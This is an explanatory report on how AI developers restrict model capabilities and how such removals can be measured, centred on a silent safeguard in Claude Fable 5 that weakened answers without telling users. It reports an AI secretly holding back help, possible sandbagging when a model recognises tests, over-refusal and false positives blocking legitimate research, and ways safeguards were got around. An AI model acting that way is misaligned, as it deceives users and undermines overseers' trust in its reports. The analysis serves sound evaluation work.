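Evo 2's developers then tested the model and found that it predicted the excluded viral sequences poorly and did about as well as chance at predicting how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses. They had intended this, and researchers who work on such viruses can see from the result that they need another tool. The developers did not train a second full-sized model with the viruses included, so the exact loss of ability remains unknown. Outside researchers later found that further training on viral genomes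 could restore some of the missing ability, so the developers' results may not hold for modified copies of the model.

### Comparison by release

In the table, "effect measured" means the effect of the restriction itself. A high score for an unrestricted model counts only if the developer also reports a score for the restricted model or its named fallback.

| Release | Topic named | Method named | Effect measured | Collateral loss reported | Checked by an outsider |
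|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, training experiment (April 2026) | Cybersecurity | No; only that it took place during training | No figure in the launch post | None in the launch post | Would require a comparison model |
| Claude Fable 5, beside Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation; frontier AI development | Classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | Through the fallback's scores in cybersecurity and biology | In part: paired scores in programming and computer use | AISI tested hacking ability and safeguards; other testers attacked the safeguards |
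| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cybersecurity, with examples of refused requests | Refusal training and system-level safeguards | The ExploitBench score is for the unrestricted model only | Unnecessary refusals by the model, without system-level safeguards | Irregular tested hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Cyber, beside Astra (2026) | Cybersecurity | Further training and vetted access | Cannot be separated from the effect of the extra training | Does not apply to the less restricted version | Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws |
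| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Hazardous biology | Filter on the pretraining text | No comparison with an unfiltered version | None attributed to the filter | Anyone can test the weights, but without an unfiltered version to compare |
| ESM3-open (2024) | Viruses; listed agents and toxins | Exclusion of sequences | No comparison cited here | None cited here | Anyone can test the weights |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Exclusion of genomes | Tested on excluded viruses, without a full-sized comparison model | Poor results for legitimate work on those viruses | Outside researchers tested whether the ability could return |

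## What happened when users were not told of a restriction?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, with a rule that the model would give weaker answers to certain requests about AI development without telling users. By Thursday the company had apologised and was replacing the hidden safeguard with a visible one. In two earlier cases, in September 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI moved users to other models without making sure they would all notice.

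### June 9: the launch

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas covered by Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published the same day, describes only these restrictions.

Anthropic described a fourth restriction in section 1.5 of the system card, on page 13 of 319. It covered the development of frontier language models (the most capable ones), including work on their training infrastructure and chips. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for this work, unlike the others, would "not be visible to the user". The company soon rewrote the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

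Anthropic imposed the restriction mainly to avoid speeding up AI development as a whole. It was especially worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was, but noted that recent models could already accelerate their own development. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which ban using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical safeguard would work even against companies willing to break them. Anthropic did not explain why it hid the restriction.

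Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests itself, but the system would make it less effective "through methods such as" altered prompts, steering vectors and small sets of added weights. The wording did not specify which of these methods Anthropic was using. Anthropic expected them to make the model worse at developing frontier models but otherwise have little effect on its behaviour, and said that Claude would continue to respond helpfully.

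Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced all the affected traffic and used Claude as much as the average customer, at least 30% of their traffic would have been affected. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. Anthropic did not say how much of the 0.03% it expected to be false positives. Outsiders could not check the estimate because affected users did not know they were affected.

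The hidden safeguard also made one claim in the launch post slightly wrong. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But sessions with hidden degradation also involved no fallback, and their users got weaker performance than Mythos 5 would have given. If Anthropic's estimate was right, these sessions were too rare to make the claim much less accurate.

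### What Anthropic published and what it kept secret

The rule itself was public from the first day. Page 13 described what subject it covered, why Anthropic wanted it, roughly how it worked and how much traffic Anthropic expected it to affect. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind (*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, 2026).

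Anthropic did not tell users whether the system had flagged a question under the rule or how much worse the answer was as a result, and users had no way to find out. It also did not publish its criteria for flagging requests, beyond a few examples.

Users whose work was near the boundary could not easily tell from the rule whether it applied to them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that no clear line separates frontier model development from other AI research, including safety research. Its author asked many friends who do safety research whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. They became very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This account covers one circle of friends over a single day, but it suggests that the policy also harmed people the 0.03% estimate did not include, because users whose requests the system never touched had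 reason to doubt their answers too.

The essay also criticises Anthropic for leaving the restriction out of the launch post. The post listed the areas the classifiers covered and then promised to inform users. A reader could easily assume that the list and the promise covered every restriction, but the promise strictly applied only to fallback, which the hidden safeguard did not use.

### June 10: the reaction

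Criticism spread on social media within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from both open-source researchers, who often object to Anthropic's closed models, and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Some developers were already suspicious. Earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and developers had complained that the changes made it worse.

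Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he proposed that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model for such work and that everyone else have access to it. Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist before leaving the company, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science, and gave the example of people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

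Others were angrier about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

"Sabotage" was a stronger word than Anthropic's description supported. Anthropic had said that it would limit the model's effectiveness, and section 1.5 does not mention planting errors in users' work. But a user who got a faulty answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls deliberate sabotage an uncharitable reading, but argues that the secrecy made people worry about it.

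Lambert objected much less to Anthropic's visible restrictions. In his Interconnects essay, he wrote that the cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and was being consistent. He asked why the company had not built a classifier to openly downgrade AI research requests too. He thought the policy would have been easier to support if all the safeguards had taken the same form. He considered a model that automatically became less intelligent without notice to be "categorically misaligned", meaning that it no longer acted on its user's behalf.

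Ball also came to accept the restrictions that Anthropic made visible. He thought the company should have known better, but credited it with correcting the mistake quickly. He considered its other safeguards crude but basically necessary for now.

### The reversal and apology

Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic gave way and told Wired and Fortune that it would make the safeguards for frontier model development visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests in the other restricted subjects did.

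*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic argued that if users see a notice whenever a request is flagged, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust enough to catch many variations, which takes time to get right. Anthropic said that because a hidden safeguard doesn't give users this feedback, it could target the safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and flag very few harmless requests by mistake.

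A spokesperson also gave a national security reason that was not in the original section 1.5. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic wanted to protect the lead that the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and in the software that makes full use of them, for example by preventing foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. This fits the card's mention of chip design, but the card referred to AI developers without adequate safeguards, wherever they were.

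At least one news report described the hidden mechanism incorrectly. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the original policy silently sent requests to a less capable model. Anthropic had explicitly ruled that out, saying that Fable 5 would still answer, but in a weakened form. The difference matters to users because they can test a named substitute separately, whereas Anthropic never offered the weakened Fable 5 as a separate model.

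The reversal dealt with the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert praised the quick response in a note he added to his essay on June 11, but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### June 11: the revised system card

On Thursday Anthropic added a dated entry to the system card's changelog. Anthropic explained there that an earlier version of the card had described the initial safeguards, and that it had updated the card to reflect changes in their behaviour. The new section 1.5 describes the visible fallback instead.

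The revision gave users more information about individual requests but less about the restriction's overall effect. Anthropic removed the estimates of 0.03% of traffic and 0.1% of organisations without giving new figures, saying only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. It also removed part of its original justification, the remark about recent models accelerating their own development.

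Anthropic did not say in the changelog entry that the first version of the safeguards had been invisible, but the entry links to the public statement that includes this fact. Someone who reads only the current card can see that the safeguards changed, but not what caused the outcry. Lambert's essay and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* both quote the original wording.

Section 7.6 of the revised card still has some information about the hidden version. The section is part of Anthropic's model welfare assessment, which considers whether its models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It confirms that Anthropic had launched the hidden safeguards and describes them as a modification of Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress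 in the model's outputs and internal activity, and it reports that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the safeguards.

Anthropic also interviewed its models about the plan, after giving them internal documents on how the safeguards worked. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns. Such statements are weak evidence about what a model wants, if it wants anything. The prototypes also made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which is more relevant to users because it shows that such interventions can do more damage than intended. Anthropic could watch for this damage during testing in a way that users later could not.

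The changelog also records that Anthropic deleted a footnote from the card's section on the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. The footnote was about how models behaved under the first safeguards, and Anthropic removed it as no longer relevant. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had similarly connected the safeguards to misalignment, because safety researchers worry about a model that appears to help while secretly holding back, and Anthropic had made its own model do this. The essay adds that holding back against competitors is a long way from plotting against humanity.

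### False positives after the change

Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported one. The commenter had asked Fable 5 to analyse and try to correct possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the system switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without being told. A slightly weakened version of the same model would probably be even harder to notice.

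Other false positives were unrelated to the reversal. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10 triggered a downgrade. The biology classifier, which had been visible from the start, probably caused it. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Because the user could see the mistake, he could report it and check whether it had stopped.

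Events soon made the effect of the change harder to isolate. On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Alberto's *Fable is Back* describes its return on July 1 with an additional classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic again promised to tell users when a request was blocked and to send that request to Opus 4.8. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who met more downgrades in July may therefore have triggered this cybersecurity measure rather than the unrelated one for AI development.

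According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API reports which classifier declined each refused request, and customers pay nothing if the refusal comes before any output. Under the hidden design, customers could not have identified the weakened answers, so they could not have disputed the charges for them.

Anthropic's claim that secrecy allowed fewer false positives is plausible, but it can't be checked from the published figures. The 0.03% estimate covered all the traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect, whether correctly or by mistake, and the revised section 1.5 gives no figure for the visible version.

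### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

Four months earlier, OpenAI had begun sending suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. At first, programmers who weren't using the trial version of its command-line tool could select GPT-5.3-Codex and get an answer from GPT-5.2 without being told.

OpenAI described the rerouting on its public page about cyber safety, and it did not present the lack of notice to users as part of the safeguard. A programmer who knew to look in the API logs could identify which model had answered. Anthropic's hidden safeguard left no comparable trace for users.

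OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Users whom its monitors had flagged by mistake were the least likely to read about the measures, because someone building an ordinary website would have little reason to read a page on cyber safety. If the answers got worse, that person might blame the new model or their own instructions.

OpenAI's checks applied to whole accounts, and wrongly flagged users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for vetted users. This is reasonable to ask of security professionals, but it meant that other users had to verify their identity because of the monitor's mistake. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone, and planned to move most checks from the account to the individual request.

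### ChatGPT in September 2025

The ChatGPT case is less like a capability restriction, because the replacement model was often more capable. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected, because OpenAI thought reasoning models would respond more safely and helpfully.

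Later that month, GPT-4o users began to notice that another model was answering some of their messages. Many were attached to GPT-4o's warm, conversational manner. OpenAI had withdrawn it in August, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. These customers had chosen the older model, so getting answers from a different one did not feel like an improvement to them, even if it scored higher on tests.

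Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded publicly that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said it could temporarily switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, which sounds broader than the acute distress in the earlier announcement. He also said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had published the general rule before it took effect, and users could get information about particular messages on request. But users had to suspect that the model had been switched before they would ask. In a conversation about grief or loneliness, a sudden change of tone may hurt before the user knows the cause. OpenAI had a serious reason to switch models, since a poor answer to someone in crisis can do great harm, but that reason alone does not explain why users should have to ask whether a switch occurred.

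### How the cases differ

In all three cases the company had published a general rule, but some users could not tell when it affected them. All three companies relied on automated detection, which makes mistakes. They differed in why they intervened and how easily users could find out.

| | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | ChatGPT, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | To avoid speeding up other AI developers, and to enforce the ban on building competing models | To prevent misuse for hacking | To respond better in sensitive conversations |
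| What answered the request | Fable 5 in a weakened form | GPT-5.2, an older model | A reasoning model or GPT-5 |
| Expected scale | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | A very small portion of traffic | Some sensitive conversations |
| Notice of the general rule | System card only, not the launch post | Public page on cyber safety | Public announcement weeks before |
| Notice at the time of use | None, by design | At first only in a trial version of one tool | On request |
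| Repair | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8, with an apology | Messages planned for the other products; access through vetting | Public explanation; the routing stayed |

The restrictions were meant to benefit different people. OpenAI said it was changing ChatGPT's answers to benefit the user, while its restriction on GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to protect possible victims of hacking. Anthropic was trying to protect the public from faster AI development, but hindering rival developers also helps it commercially. That doesn't show its safety reason was insincere, but it makes it harder for outsiders to take the policy on trust, and Ball and Lambert both suspected a commercial purpose.

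Anthropic was also the only one that deliberately withheld notice to make its safeguard work, and its correction provided the most complete notice. The repairs still came too late for people who had already received an affected answer, though GPT-5.3-Codex users with access to the logs could find out which model had answered. Researchers using Fable 5 could not learn from notices on new requests which answers from the first days had been weakened.

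## How can the size of a removal be measured?

Testing only the released model cannot show how much a restriction has weakened it. A low score may mean that the model never had the ability, that refusals or filters block an ability it still has, or that the test missed what the model can do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports, for example, that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, did much worse than leading American models at building software exploits, although Moonshot had not announced any removal. The article links the gap to a US official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, K3 may have learned little about hacking because Fable's safeguards block most such answers. But the score would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into security.

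The test setup also affects the result. Agarwal (2026) audited K3 both on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was on and the model reasoned before answering, and on a copy hosted elsewhere without the filter or the reasoning. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers single scores too unstable for policy use. Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

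A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on some biology tests. He doesn't claim to have shown that the two findings are connected.

Some tests are too coarse to detect the loss of a capability. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise security tests that count crashing a program as a successful attack, because the hardest work comes after the crash. If a restriction only affected that later work, such a test would show no loss. A test can also be too easy, since two versions of a model could both score near 100% and still differ greatly on harder work. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to capture what the model could do.

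### Three measures

The size of a removal can be measured by comparing the released model, $M_1$, with an unrestricted version, $M_0$, on the same test under the same conditions. Let $s(M,T)$ be the share of tasks in a set $T$ that model $M$ completes. Let $R$ be a set of restricted tasks and $N$ a set of legitimate tasks in nearby subjects.

The loss on restricted tasks is

$$L = s(M_0,R) - s(M_1,R).$$

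If the unrestricted version completes 80% of the tasks and the released model 30%, $L$ is 50 percentage points.

The collateral loss is the same subtraction on the legitimate tasks:

$$C = s(M_0,N) - s(M_1,N).$$

For example, a developer that restricts a model's capabilities in dangerous virology should also test the model on ordinary virology and immunology. A broad academic test would contain so few questions on those fields that a serious loss in them would barely change the score.

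The recovered share is the part of the loss that someone can undo with a stated amount of effort. Write $M_1^{+}$ for the released model after that effort, which might be 1,000 steps of further training or two days of attempts by an expert to get around the safeguards. Then

$$\rho = \frac{s(M_1^{+},R) - s(M_1,R)}{L}.$$

If the released model in the example rises from 30% to 70%, $\rho$ is 40/50, or 80%. A high value after little effort suggests that the ability was suppressed rather than removed.

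Further training can also teach a model something new, which would inflate $\rho$. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on some facts and testing on others that could not be inferred from them. Skills are hard to split this cleanly, so testers can instead give the unrestricted version the same extra training. If it improves as much as the released model, the training probably taught both versions something new.

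Chance also affects all three measures when $M_0$ comes from a separate training run, as it must for a data filter, because even two runs on the same data can produce different models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general text of mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

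Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. The released model solved 81.0% of these tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the security material.

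The loss $L$ is therefore 9.5 points, or about 10% of the original score, but the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. A developer could truthfully describe the same result as a fall of about 10% in successes or a doubling of failures, so the two scores themselves are more informative than either summary.

Allowing three attempts may make the loss look smaller. If, unrealistically, all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves 90.5% within three attempts would solve about 54% on the first, and one that solves 81.0% would solve about 43%. The loss on a single attempt would be about 12 points, or more than a fifth of the original score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this only illustrates how the scoring rule can change the measured loss.

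The comparison is also a better measure of growth in capability than of removal. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro still did better on cyber tasks than its predecessor, K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot seems to have prevented part of an increase in hacking skill without removing the skill K3 already had. Maier considers the comparison valuable but notes that 81% is still a high score on realistic exploit tasks.

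### How many tasks are enough?

A difference of 9.5 points could be mostly chance if the test is short. If the two versions' results are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two scores and $n$ is the number of tasks. For Moonshot's scores this comes to about 96 points divided by the square root of $n$. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many tasks.

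| Number of tasks | Margin around the 9.5-point loss | A test of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | ±21 points | Smallest size that fits Moonshot's published scores |
| 41 | ±15 points | ExploitBench |
| 100 | ±10 points | |
| 400 | ±5 points | |
| 898 | ±3 points | ExploitGym |

With fewer than about 100 tasks, the margin of error is wider than the loss itself. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the same problem when they tested the older Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wider range of uncertainty for K3 than for the other models because K3's estimate is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *ExploitGym*, which has 898 tasks drawn from real flaws, would give a much narrower range.

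Maier doesn't give the number of tasks in Moonshot's test, but the scores suggest that it was small. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reprints Moonshot's results for two other models on the same test, 85.7% and 57.1%. Together with 81.0% and 90.5%, these match 18, 12, 17 and 19 successes out of 21, and no smaller number of tasks fits all four scores. A larger number, such as 42, could also fit, but it would be a coincidence for every score to fall on a multiple of 1/21.

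If there were 21 tasks, the 9.5-point loss was a difference of two tasks. Both versions faced the same tasks, so the relevant evidence is how many tasks only one of them solved. In the clearest case, the unrestricted version solved two tasks that the released model failed, and the released model solved none that the unrestricted version failed. Even then, if chance alone decided which version solved each of the two, the same version would solve both half the time. The removal plausibly still reduced the model's hacking skill, since Moonshot took out the material that had been building it, but the test would provide very little evidence of how large the reduction was.

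According to IT之家, Moonshot's released model scored 74.7% on ExploitBench and 20.7% on ExploitGym. These scores show how much ability remains and how much the result depends on the test, but they don't show how much was removed, because the table has no matching scores for the unrestricted version. The table's general programming results also cover only the released model, so they can't show how much the removal reduced general programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 on one of Moonshot's long programming tests, 61.2% against 55.95%, but it might have improved more without the removal.

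Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). By early December there seemed to be no technical report on the model and no published outside test of its hacking ability. K3's weights, by contrast, came with a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and the security company Irregular tested K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In late November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* described an outside test that covered two other Chinese open-weight models but not K3.1 Pro.

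Anyone with enough computing power can now test the released K3.1 Pro and try to restore the missing skill. Few groups could afford to train it further, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision. Moonshot's test is also too short to measure the recovered share, $\rho$, precisely. If the restricted model solves two fewer tasks than the unrestricted one, solving one more would raise $\rho$ from zero to 50%. Outsiders would need a longer test and the unrestricted version, which only Moonshot has.

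### Refusals can look like missing knowledge

The rule for scoring refusals can also change how large a restriction appears. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but answers more questions on sensitive subjects.

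On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. When refusals did not count as correct answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. The two models have the same weights, so the 15-point gap reflects Astra's higher refusal rate, but a tester who saw only the scores might mistake it for a difference in biological knowledge. The full effect of OpenAI's restrictions could be larger, because GPT-Rosalind-6 also refuses some questions.

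OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability safety training might be hiding. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a sign of High biological capability. Leaving out refused questions estimates how well a model does when it answers, but this can mislead if the model refuses mainly the hardest or mainly the easiest questions. Counting refusals as failures comes closest to what a user of the restricted model gets.

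On the same day, OpenAI corrected a biology score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original test had allowed web search, but the comparison models had been tested without it. Some of the losses that developers want to measure are not much larger than this 2.4-point error.

### False positives when misuse is rare

If a classifier flags a share $f$ of the legitimate tasks in a field, and these are typical of the field, the collateral loss is

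$$C = f\,[s(M_0,N) - s(F,N)],$$

where $F$ is the fallback model. Take the 8.2-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 at inferring what a molecule does. If Fable 5's classifiers flagged a tenth of such questions, the average collateral loss would be only 0.8 points.

When prohibited requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 500 are prohibited, and its classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 475 prohibited requests and 9,995 harmless ones.

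| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,470 | 989,530 | 1,000,000 |

About 95% of the flagged requests (9,995 of 10,470) are harmless. Among all requests, harmless ones outnumber prohibited ones by almost 2,000 to one, so flagging a small percentage of the harmless requests and nearly all of the prohibited ones still yields far more harmless requests than prohibited ones.

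A developer could report that its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, while a critic could say that 95% of the classifier's flags are wrong, and both would be correct. The 1% figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how often work will be interrupted. The 95% figure matters more when the company decides what to do with flagged users, because suspending all of them would punish mostly innocent people. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about two thirds of the flags wrong.

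An average over all traffic can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from virologists, and the classifier flags 30% of those requests. If they are all harmless, that produces 3,000 false positives, yet the rate across the whole service can still be 1%. Frequent users also encounter more errors. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

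The 95% catch rate in the example applies to ordinary prohibited requests. Measuring the recovered share requires a separate test in which skilled people try to get past the classifier.

### Testing before and after safeguards

In March 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, asked companies to publish safety evaluations of their models both before and after mitigation. Their paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), defines a pre-mitigation model as one without safety measures, which answers every request it can. The post-mitigation model has safeguards, such as refusal training or filters.

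They argue that a company needs both tests to decide how it can safely release a model. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, offering it through an API might be safe, but publishing its weights would be unsafe. If it lacks dangerous abilities but answers dangerous requests anyway, the current release may do little harm, though the weak refusals would be a reason to worry about a more capable successor.

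Their review found that few companies had reported both. The table combines its findings with those in the shorter version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025).

| Developer and models | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed scores and methods | Detailed scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether "low-refusal" versions crossed set thresholds | None reported |
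| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None reported | More frequent refusals, without the rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Cyber tests "without guardrails", though the models still refused some requests | Unclear; one sentence on biological and chemical risk did not identify the version |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None reported | A basic test of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | None reported | None reported |

Bowen and colleagues also tried the comparison. They had no access to unrestricted versions, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They turned some of these into open requests and kept the 39 that another model classified as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Both tests were needed to show that the models appeared to know about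 the same amount of chemistry but differed in how often they complied. With only 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration rather than a safety assessment.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even if the model can't do anything dangerous, because it shows whether the refusals will be good enough for a more capable model. This is their reply to the objection that a company only needs to prove a model safe in one way. They accept that making an unrestricted version creates something worth stealing, but think that strict security can manage this risk.

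Their definition works less well for abilities that a developer has removed by filtering the training data, because a model trained on filtered data can answer every request and still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

Disclosure practice has changed unevenly since 2025. Anthropic had reported only thresholds but now publishes some paired scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI has published results for GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra, which share weights but refuse at different rates. Moonshot, an open-weight developer, has published a comparison that covers the effect of training data. Bowen and colleagues had found reporting by open-weight developers especially poor.

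Outside testers have also gained more access. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers mostly worked with models that had safeguards on. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI warned that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error had given the model a better starting position than intended. It added that better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. The test shows that the model is highly capable without safeguards, but it does not measure how much the safeguards reduce that capability.

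### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested variants of one model that had the same weights but different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes one variant with no biological safeguards, another that kept the model's own refusals but had the outside biological classifiers switched off, and others with the full safeguards planned for release.

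OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, three weeks before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the variants scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than how much help the public would get.

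SecureBio also tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The variant without safeguards scored 69.8%. The variants with full safeguards refused every request, so on this test the safeguards withheld all of that ability.

Almost all of this protection came from the classifiers. Without them, the first version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, which SecureBio considered less risky but still potentially useful to an attacker. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

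A tester with only the fully protected versions would have seen 100% refusals before and after the correction. The missing layer of protection would have mattered if someone got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio found it by testing variants that OpenAI supplied but the public cannot use, so other researchers can't repeat the test without OpenAI's permission.

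## What were users told when other products were deliberately weakened?

Governments and companies released deliberately weakened products long before AI developers did. Some published a figure for how much worse the public version was, while others said nothing until someone noticed the restriction. The table shows how much users of five such products knew about whether a restriction existed, whether it affected what they were doing, and how much it weakened the product.

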